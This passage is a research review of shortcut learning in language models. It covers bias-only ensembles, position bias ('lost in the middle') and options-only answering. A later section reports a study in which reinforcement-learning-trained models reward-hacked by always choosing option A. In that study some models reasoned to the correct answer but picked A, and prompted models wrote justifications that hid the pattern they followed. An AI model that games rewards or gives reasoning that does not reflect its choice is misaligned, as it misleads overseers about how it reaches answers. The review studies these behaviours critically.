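Li and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, though they test classification rather than reading comprehension. Four of their five datasets contain images, and the fifth is CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset that Puli and colleagues also used. Their generative model learns to write comments after a marker for "toxic" or "not toxic". To classify a comment, it picks the marker that makes the text more probable.

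In their main comparison, generative training raised accuracy on the worst group of comments from 53.3 to 61.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.6 to 79.8%. The networks differed, since the discriminative one was an encoder with 67 million parameters and the generative one a text-generating transformer with 42 million. But Li and colleagues also trained the text-generating network discriminatively, which removes that difference. All the models started from random weights:

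| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Predict the label | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Encoder | Predict the label, with classes balanced | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Text-generating | Predict the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Text-generating | Predict the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Text-generating | Predict the text from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The last two rows show the effect of the objective most clearly. Both models had the same structure and size, and both learned to predict the words of the comments. Putting the label before the text instead of after it raised the worst-group score by 26 points. To get this gain, the model had to learn how the text depends on the label, not just how to generate text.

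The table also contains evidence for other causes. With the same discriminative objective, the encoder did almost 18 points better on the worst group than the text-generating network, so the choice of network mattered too. Balancing the two classes in the encoder's training raised its worst-group score by nearly 5 points and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only half a point. The generative model gained 3 points more than that but lost about 10 points of ordinary accuracy.

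Some of the generative model's gain might also come from labeling more comments as toxic. If the worst group consists of toxic comments that models tend to miss, this would raise the model's score on that group and lower it on the far more numerous harmless comments, even if the model relied just as much on mentions of demographic groups. Scores for every group would help rule this out.

Li and colleagues also measured the training signal directly. They treated toxic comments about Black people as the minority group and recorded the average gradient size for each group during training. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient quickly fell to almost nothing, while the minority's started high and faded later. In the generative model, the two stayed about equal and rose slightly. These results match the saturation argument's prediction in a real text dataset. But a large gradient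 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is learning the intended solution, since a generative model can always improve its prediction of some word, including words unrelated to toxicity.

Generative training isn't always better. Li and colleagues compared two linear classifiers on artificial data with an intended feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and over a thousand random numbers. When the intended feature varied little within each class, the generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples, whereas the discriminative one needed thousands. When they made the intended feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and minority examples. They conclude that generative classifiers give more weight to features that are consistent within a class. That could be a disadvantage in reading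 comprehension, because paraphrases vary more than repeated words do.

### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

If researchers already know which shortcut they want to prevent, they can build it into a separate model. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model, which can use nothing but the shortcut. They then freeze it and train the main model, combining the two models' probabilities for each possible answer:

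p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p comes from the main model and b from the bias-only model. The softmax formula amounts to multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Training computes the loss from p̂ but adjusts only the main model. At test time, predictions come from the main model alone.

Suppose each of 100 questions has two possible answers, the shortcut is right on 90 of the questions, and the bias-only model always gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. Before training, the main model gives each answer 0.5, so the combined probability of the right answer, p̂, is 0.9 on the 90 shortcut questions and 0.1 on the other 10. Each question contributes 1 − p̂ to the gradient. The shortcut questions therefore pull the main model towards the shortcut by 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the exceptions push it away by 10 × 0.9 = 9, which cancels the pull. In ordinary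 training, each question would initially contribute 0.5, so the net pull towards the shortcut would be 45 − 5 = 40.

The intended cue points to the right answer in all 100 questions, so its pull is 9 + 9 = 18, compared with 50 at the start of ordinary training. The method therefore deliberately causes loss saturation on the shortcut questions from the first step, before the main model has learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the training pressure on the main model to solve the questions the shortcut can answer, which effectively leaves it less data to learn from.

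They also developed a version called the learned mixin, which multiplies log b by a weight g(x) that the main model computes for each question. The main model can then give the bias-only model less weight where the shortcut is unlikely to work. But it can also set g to nearly zero everywhere and go back to learning the shortcut, so they added a penalty to discourage that.

For SQuAD, the bias-only model scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question, weighting rare words more heavily. The main model was an updated BiDAF. With the learned mixin and the penalty, its F1 on the harder version of Jia and Liang's test rose from 42.5 to 51.8, while its F1 on ordinary questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9. Without the penalty, g averaged only 0.13 and the adversarial score didn't improve. The simpler formula without g reached 47.2 on the adversarial test and lost only 2 points on ordinary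 questions.

The 9-point gain is probably somewhat inflated. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test questions, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. They also left numbers and pronouns out of the word overlap because the adversarial sentences never repeat the ones in the question. A bias-only model without that adjustment gave a score of 48.3.

A second experiment removed all questions whose answers were places from TriviaQA's training set and tested on those questions, so a model that had learned to avoid place names would do badly. The bias-only model was given only each word's named-entity type. Exact match on the place questions rose from 41.2 to 47.8, and on ordinary questions it fell by only 1.5 points. When questions about people were held out instead, the gain was 4.7 points.

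### When every answer is in the first sentence

Clark and colleagues' training sets contained some questions on which the shortcut failed. *Look at the First Sentence* tests an extreme case by training only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence. After this training, BERT scored 85.8 F1 on test questions with answers in the first sentence, but 12.1 on those with answers in later sentences. When trained on the same set using the learned mixin and a bias-only model that simply favoured the first sentence, it scored 85.2 and 79.8 respectively.

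The researchers also tried changing the data, by shuffling the sentences of each passage. These are F1 scores on the whole SQuAD development set:

| Training | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all in the first sentence | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Same questions, simple ensemble | 28.4 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
| Same questions, learned mixin | 62.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| Same questions, sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |
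| Random SQuAD questions, same number | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

The simple ensemble did so little because the researchers gave its bias-only model too weak a preference for the first sentence. They set log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for the rest, which multiplies the odds of a first-sentence answer by e, or about 2.7. That is far too little for a cue that is always right, so the main model still had to learn the cue. In the learned mixin, g averaged 7.42 for BERT, which multiplies the odds by about 1,700. Learning where the answer was then did little to improve the ensemble's predictions, so the main model could mostly learn which words answered the question.

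This recovery is striking because nothing in the training questions contradicted the cue. In Tu and colleagues' experiments on sentence pairs, by contrast, pretraining stopped helping once they removed the exceptions from the training data. But position alone doesn't determine the answer. A model that looks only at the first sentence still has to pick out the right words from it, and its method may work in other sentences too. That method could still be word matching, so the recovery shows that the model lost its preference for the first sentence but doesn't show that it learned to read as intended.

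The learned mixin also made no real difference when the researchers trained BERT on all of SQuAD. Ordinary training already gave nearly identical scores on questions whose answers are in the first sentence (88.7) and on the others (88.6). This fits the mixing experiment by Shinoda and colleagues, which suggested that ordinary SQuAD training would produce little position bias.

### Whether the gains come from using shortcuts less

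Researchers often judge these methods by scores on other datasets. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) also measured reliance on particular cues by comparing exact-match scores on SQuAD questions where a cue works and where it fails. They used the gap between the two confidence intervals, rather than between the averages, to avoid counting random variation.

They then tried three methods of reducing BERT's reliance on several cues, one cue at a time. The first was the learned mixin. The second, confidence regularisation, trains the model to be less confident on questions that the cue can answer. The third, a simple baseline, repeats questions from the rarer group until the two groups are equally common in training.

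Confidence regularisation raised F1 on other datasets the most, by 2.3 points on average, but not because the model relied less on the cues. When the researchers used it against the tendency to pick answers close to the question's words, F1 rose by an average of 2.8 points on three other datasets and by 7.5 points on Natural Questions, but measured reliance on that cue also rose by 1.1 points. The learned mixin reduced reliance the most on average but lowered F1 on the other datasets by 5.3 points.

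Repeating the rarer questions was the only method that consistently reduced reliance on the targeted cues, and it changes the data rather than the objective. It had almost no effect on the other datasets, with an average change of −0.45 points. All three methods also increased reliance on other cues, by 0.3 to 0.6 points on average.

Mikula and colleagues point out that datasets share shortcuts. This explains why relying less on a cue may not improve results on a new dataset, but it does not explain why confidence regularisation did improve them. Training a model to be less confident may have benefits unrelated to the cue. They also chose the learned mixin's settings using one cue and applied them to all the others, although they found that the best settings differed between cues. The method's poor results may therefore partly reflect unsuitable settings.

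### Reweighting examples by their gradients

A method from 2026 doesn't require a description of the shortcut. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, compare the gradient from each training example with the gradient from a separate validation set. If the two point in different directions, learning from the example probably won't help on the validation set. They also compute how much of the example's gradient comes from the words of the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. The shortcut score combines the two:

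S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

A is the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. R is the answer's share of the gradient. An example with score S has a training weight of e^(−3S). For instance, an example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and a weight of about 0.17, so it counts about a sixth as much as an example with a score of zero. A further step removes part of the gradient from suspect examples.

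Cao and colleagues tested this on three artificial tasks with a transformer of only 3.2 million parameters. In one, the task is to determine whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9% with their method. Reweighting alone raised it to 40.1%. The 87.9% figure is uncertain because a later table in the paper gives 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings.

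The training data followed the shortcut rule for 70% of examples and the true rule for only 30%. If Cao and colleagues assigned the labels this way, the shortcut was the more accurate rule on the training set, and ordinary training should have favoured it, as in Coloured MNIST. The 500 validation examples all followed the true rule and so indicated which rule to learn, which means the network didn't learn the true rule from biased data alone. Adding those 500 examples to the ordinary training set would be a useful control, but none of the eleven methods compared does this.

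### Inferring a cause from a remedy

A remedy can work without correcting whatever went wrong. In the first-sentence experiment, BERT recovered when the researchers changed the data by shuffling the sentences, and also when they changed the objective by using the learned mixin. It recovered partly, to 50.5 F1, when they randomised the position numbers that BERT receives with each word. Since changing either the data or the objective worked, we can't conclude from a remedy's success that it identified the sole cause.

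These results show only that, with those questions and that network, the shortcut required both skewed data and ordinary training. A different objective prevented it, and ordinary training produced no such preference on a random sample of questions. Which one to blame depends on what we think a learner could reasonably have inferred. Here it seems fairer to blame the data, since nothing in the 28,263 questions suggested that an answer might appear after the first sentence.

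Many remedies add information as well as changing the objective. The bias-only models encode a researcher's knowledge of which cue is unreliable, and Cao and colleagues' validation set contains only examples of the right rule. The success of these remedies shows that a network can avoid a shortcut when training includes a hint about it. It doesn't show that the ordinary objective was defective, because the training questions alone can't reveal that a cue which always works in them will fail elsewhere.

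Failed remedies are also weak evidence. If *Look at the First Sentence* had tested only the simple ensemble, it might have concluded that changing the objective hardly helps, when the problem was that the correction was too weak.

Generative training is more informative about the objective's effect because it doesn't specify which cue the model should avoid. Li and colleagues' matched networks are good evidence that the discriminative objective contributes to shortcut learning in comment classification, even though generative training lowered ordinary accuracy. Lewis and Fan's result makes the same conclusion plausible for reading comprehension but doesn't establish it.

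## Whether shortcuts persist in large language models without a task-specific training set

Nearly every model discussed so far learned from a dataset that researchers suspected of bias or had biased themselves. A large language model can answer questions about a passage when prompted, without being fine-tuned on SQuAD or RACE. If shortcuts come from biased reading datasets, a prompted model should be largely free of them. Any it does have must come from its pretraining text, the examples in the prompt, later training (such as reinforcement learning), or the network itself.

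Benchmark questions are public and may have leaked into pretraining data, which would distort tests of whether large language models use shortcuts. A model that answers correctly without the passage may be remembering the question, which would make it look more dependent on shortcuts than it is. If it remembers a question designed to defeat shortcuts, it may look less dependent than it is.

### Answering from the options alone

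Sugawara and colleagues' BERT could learn from RACE's training questions which options tend to be correct. Prompted models can also do well without seeing the question, despite not being trained on the benchmark for that purpose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC, MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. The scores describe models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

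All twelve models scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would get about 25%. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only score slightly.

Without written reasoning, a few models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored about as well on SuperGPQA when they saw only the answer options as when they also saw the question. Their ordinary scores may therefore depend heavily on cues in the options. With written reasoning, the gap between the two scores widened noticeably, so the models made more use of the question.

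Balepur and colleagues object to treating every success at answering from the options alone as a flaw, because some of it may be legitimate inference. A student unsure of an answer can still rule out false options. The researchers sorted 180 pieces of model reasoning about ARC questions by strategy. The models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, looked for patterns, or tried to guess the missing question. They also used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the correct option, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

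An example from *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), an earlier study of the same ability, shows how hard such a guess is to interpret. Given only the options "skeletal", "digestive", "endocrine" and "reproductive" systems, the model guessed that the question was which system produces hormones, and correctly chose the endocrine system. But the options give little reason to expect a question about hormones rather than digestion. The model may have learned what science exams tend to ask, been lucky, or been trained on that question. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out such leakage in their own results either, though none of the guesses they examined repeated the original question exactly.

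A model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning passed several checks, and GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from it more than 90% of the time. These results show that the reasoning was consistent with the answers, but they don't establish that it produced them.

Changing the options is a more direct test. The options for one question, about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle as the odd one out. This is only one question, but here the model clearly used a shortcut that the question's writer had made possible.

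Whether skilled inference counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. ARC is meant to test science knowledge, including that spiders don't eat grass, so a model that uses this fact to eliminate an option is using a relevant skill. In reading comprehension, the relevant skill is getting the answer from the passage. A model that used only the four options to work out why Alice returned her letter would be relying on partial evidence, however clever the inference. The objection is therefore much stronger for knowledge tests like these three than for reading tests such as RACE.

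*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, distinguishes questions that contain shortcuts from those that models can answer from the answer options alone. Models scored much higher on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on questions flagged for shortcuts. Many of the questions answerable from the options alone are probably easy for other reasons, so counting them all as shortcuts would exaggerate how much shortcuts raise scores.

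### Distractors and the position of the answer

A prompted model that relies on word matching should do badly when other texts in the prompt resemble the question. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, correctly answered 76% of 3,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset when it read only the document containing the answer. Its accuracy averaged 56.6% on a different set of 452 questions, with 19 irrelevant documents added.

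The loss of about 20 points is a rough estimate, because the questions and the scoring differed. The longer text may explain part of it. A retrieval system had also chosen the added documents for their relevance to the question, which involves more than shared words. Adding one misleading sentence, as Jia and Liang did, would test word matching better because it barely lengthens the text.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of position more precisely by moving the document with the answer while keeping the question and the other documents the same, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results. Vicuna's accuracy was 62.8% with the answer in the first of the 20 documents, 51.3% in the fifteenth and 63.5% in the last. Researchers call this U-shaped pattern "lost in the middle". This effect is much weaker than the position shortcut that BERT learned when every training answer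 was in the first sentence.

Ma and colleagues found similar dips in Qwen2.5 models from 2024. Evidence on newer systems is mixed. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that Hunyuan-A13B, a 2025 model, gave the correct answer a particularly low probability when the relevant text was 30 to 80% of the way through a long input. Further pretraining on long texts substantially reduced this weakness.

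By contrast, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable U-shape when it placed instructions for coding agents at five positions in a file. The study couldn't rule out a small effect, and following a standing instruction is a different task from finding an answer.

### Two explanations of the position effect

One explanation is the structure of the network. Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each word attend only to itself and earlier words. Suppose each word spreads its attention evenly, as it roughly does before training. In a three-word text, the last word gets a third of its information from each word in the first layer. In the second layer it averages the three words again, but the second and third now already contain information from earlier ones. As a result, 61% of its information comes from the first word, 28% from the second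 and 11% from itself. More layers shift the weight further towards the start of the text.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a general formula for this effect. If x is a word's position in a long text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence on the last word after H layers is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, the influence is the same throughout the text. With two layers, it falls from about 2.3 a tenth of the way through to 0.69 halfway through.

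Chowdhury explains why models also do well at the end by adding residual connections, which carry each word's own representation past a layer unchanged. If each layer in the three-word example takes half its output from the residual connection and half from attention, the words' shares of influence after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle word has the least influence even before training.

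Chowdhury tested this on a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, measuring how much a small change at each position affected the output. The results closely matched the theory, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The U-shape survived pretraining, after which the strongest influence was about 1,000 times the weakest, up from about 100 times. Chowdhury acknowledges that influence is not the same as accuracy. Vicuna still answered about half the questions correctly when the answer was in the middle, so if its influence is similarly uneven, it must compensate for most of the unevenness.

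Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, also attribute the preference for the start to the causal mask, but they give position encodings a larger role in explaining the preference for the end. Common encodings weaken attention between distant words, which favours recent ones. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines masking, residual connections and position encodings into one theory. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions of each word's influence had about 85% less error than those of two simpler theories.

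The other explanation is what training requires a model to retrieve. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama 3.2 model from random weights on lists of 64 words. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven words. Models trained on the whole-list task tended to begin with the first words, while those trained on the other task were better at recalling the latest ones. When they trained GPT-2 on both tasks together, it recalled words at the beginning and end better than those in the middle on the whole-list task. Llama still recalled almost everything, but began from either end of the list.

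Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the U-shape is an adaptation to a mix of demands, some for information from anywhere in the text and some for recent information. But every position matters equally in the whole-list task, so the demand alone can't explain the preference for the start. On the same task, a recurrent network that reads in order also favoured the start, but T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, didn't, so the results support a role for the network too. Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure how often either demand occurs in ordinary pretraining text.

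An experiment can separate the two explanations only if it varies the network independently of where useful information appears in the training data. Wu and colleagues did this with small attention networks. Each input contained eight labelled items, followed by another item from the same class as at least one of the eight, and the network had to give the matching label. The test items came from new classes, so the network couldn't rely on memorised labels.

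When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training inputs, networks with a causal mask still favoured earlier positions, so the data can't explain that preference. Deeper networks showed it more strongly. When the match was always first or last in training, a network with only a causal mask learned to favour the start but not the end. Adding position encodings let it learn both preferences, and its accuracy across positions was then U-shaped. The U-shape didn't appear with balanced data or with the other position biases tested.

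In these networks, the U-shape required both biased data and a network that could represent position. The result may not hold for full language models, because Wu and colleagues' theory leaves out residual connections, which produce the preference for the end in Chowdhury's account. Their networks may also have lacked these connections.

Ma and colleagues ran the data half of this experiment on a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Vicuna on the same questions with the same correct answers, changing only the order of the documents. In one version, the irrelevant documents were in the order a search system had ranked them, with the most misleading first. In the other, their order was random. In both, the document with the answer could be anywhere:

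| Training of Vicuna-7B | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.8% | 52.3% | 63.5% |
| Documents in search order | 53.3% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Documents in random order | 62.2% | 65.2% | 65.3% |

Training on documents in search order taught the model to give less weight to early documents, which was reasonable given its training data. If a document that seems to answer the question has a 50% chance of appearing as a distractor in the first position but only a 10% chance in the last, the same document is five times stronger evidence in the last position than in the first. Random order removes that information, and the resulting curve was nearly flat. Ma and colleagues also ran training with the search order reversed, which shifted the preference back towards the start. Always putting the answer late produced the strongest preference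 for the end.

These results show that training data can create or remove a position preference in a pretrained model. They don't show where Vicuna's original U-shape came from, since suitable training might also correct a bias that came from the network. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain networks with and without the components suspected of causing the bias, both on ordinary text and on text where useful information is equally likely to appear anywhere.

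### A position shortcut learned through reinforcement learning

Later training can also give a language model a position shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (August 2026), Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar turned GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,266 questions, rewarding correct options and the required format. The correct option was always A in one version of the training set and could be any of the four letters in the other. These maths questions had no passages, so they don't test reading.

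On 135 new questions with the correct options in random positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right after training on the balanced version and chose A 33% of the time. After training on the biased version, it got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B also fell to 31% accuracy, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

The shortcut emerged during optimisation, as the models didn't begin with a strong preference for A. When the preference developed and how strong it finally became varied between models and between the three random seeds.

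The biased data made the shortcut possible, since always choosing A earned as much reward as solving every problem. But the same data and training method had very different effects on different models, so something about the models affected which rule they learned. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B adopted the shortcut while the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B largely avoided it. Shinoda and colleagues similarly found that BERT and RoBERTa learned different things from questions that every shortcut could answer.

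Some models could still solve the problems after learning the shortcut. For example, when asked how much more one juice box cost than another, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated $2, which was option D, but chose A. Mishra and colleagues estimated how often a model reached the right answer in its reasoning but chose the wrong option. For Qwen2.5-3B, the estimate was 19% when they checked the final number in the reasoning and 66% when they asked another language model to judge, so the exact rate is very uncertain.

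The order of training may have contributed to this split. The models first learned to give only a letter, then to answer before reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. A model could therefore have learned to choose A before training encouraged it to connect its choice to its reasoning. Training models to reason first from the start would test this.

The shortcut sometimes carried over to other subjects. On 50 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A an average of 77% of the time after biased training and 27% after balanced training. Another 200 training steps on balanced maths questions helped some models on maths, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. Fifty questions are too few for precise estimates, but the change is large enough to suggest that a prompted model could apply a shortcut learned in later training to a task that the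 training did not include.

Examples in the prompt can also lead a model to use a shortcut, without changing its weights. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was A. Accuracy dropped by up to 36%, and the models wrote reasoning that justified choosing A without mentioning the pattern.

### Planted shortcuts in models that reason in hidden states

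Some models carry out intermediate reasoning steps as lists of numbers instead of words. COCONUT trains a model to do this by feeding its hidden state back in as the next input. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (December 2025) to test whether it would learn shortcuts they had planted in the training data.

The MMLU training questions were arranged so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C, while the test answers were spread evenly. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the model apparently still used the questions to some extent, but about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after ordinary training.

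For HotpotQA, the researchers put an extra passage before each training question that was about the correct answer but didn't state that it was the answer. In their example, "Trump recently visited China" comes before a question asking who is president of the United States. After this training, the model scored nearly 100% when the extra passage was about the correct answer, 13% with no extra passage, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the extra passages scored slightly above 60% in all three tests. Passages about wrong answers therefore did little harm unless the model had been trained to rely on such passages.

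Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning in hidden states encourages shortcuts. In the HotpotQA experiment, the model reasoned in words during the first pass over the training data, and hidden states replaced some of those words from the second pass onwards. When the extra passage was about a wrong answer, the share of errors that followed it rose from 20% after the first pass to nearly 100% after the second. But the model had also seen the biased examples twice by then. The main experiments don't include a model that trained on the same examples for just as long while still reasoning in words, which would be needed to separate the two causes.

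Another of their results makes it less likely that the hidden states caused the shortcut learning. In a separate test, they swapped reasoning steps between MMLU questions. Llama's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when the steps were in words, but stayed at about 61% when they were hidden states. If the hidden steps have so little effect on the answer, the model could probably have learned the planted shortcuts without them.
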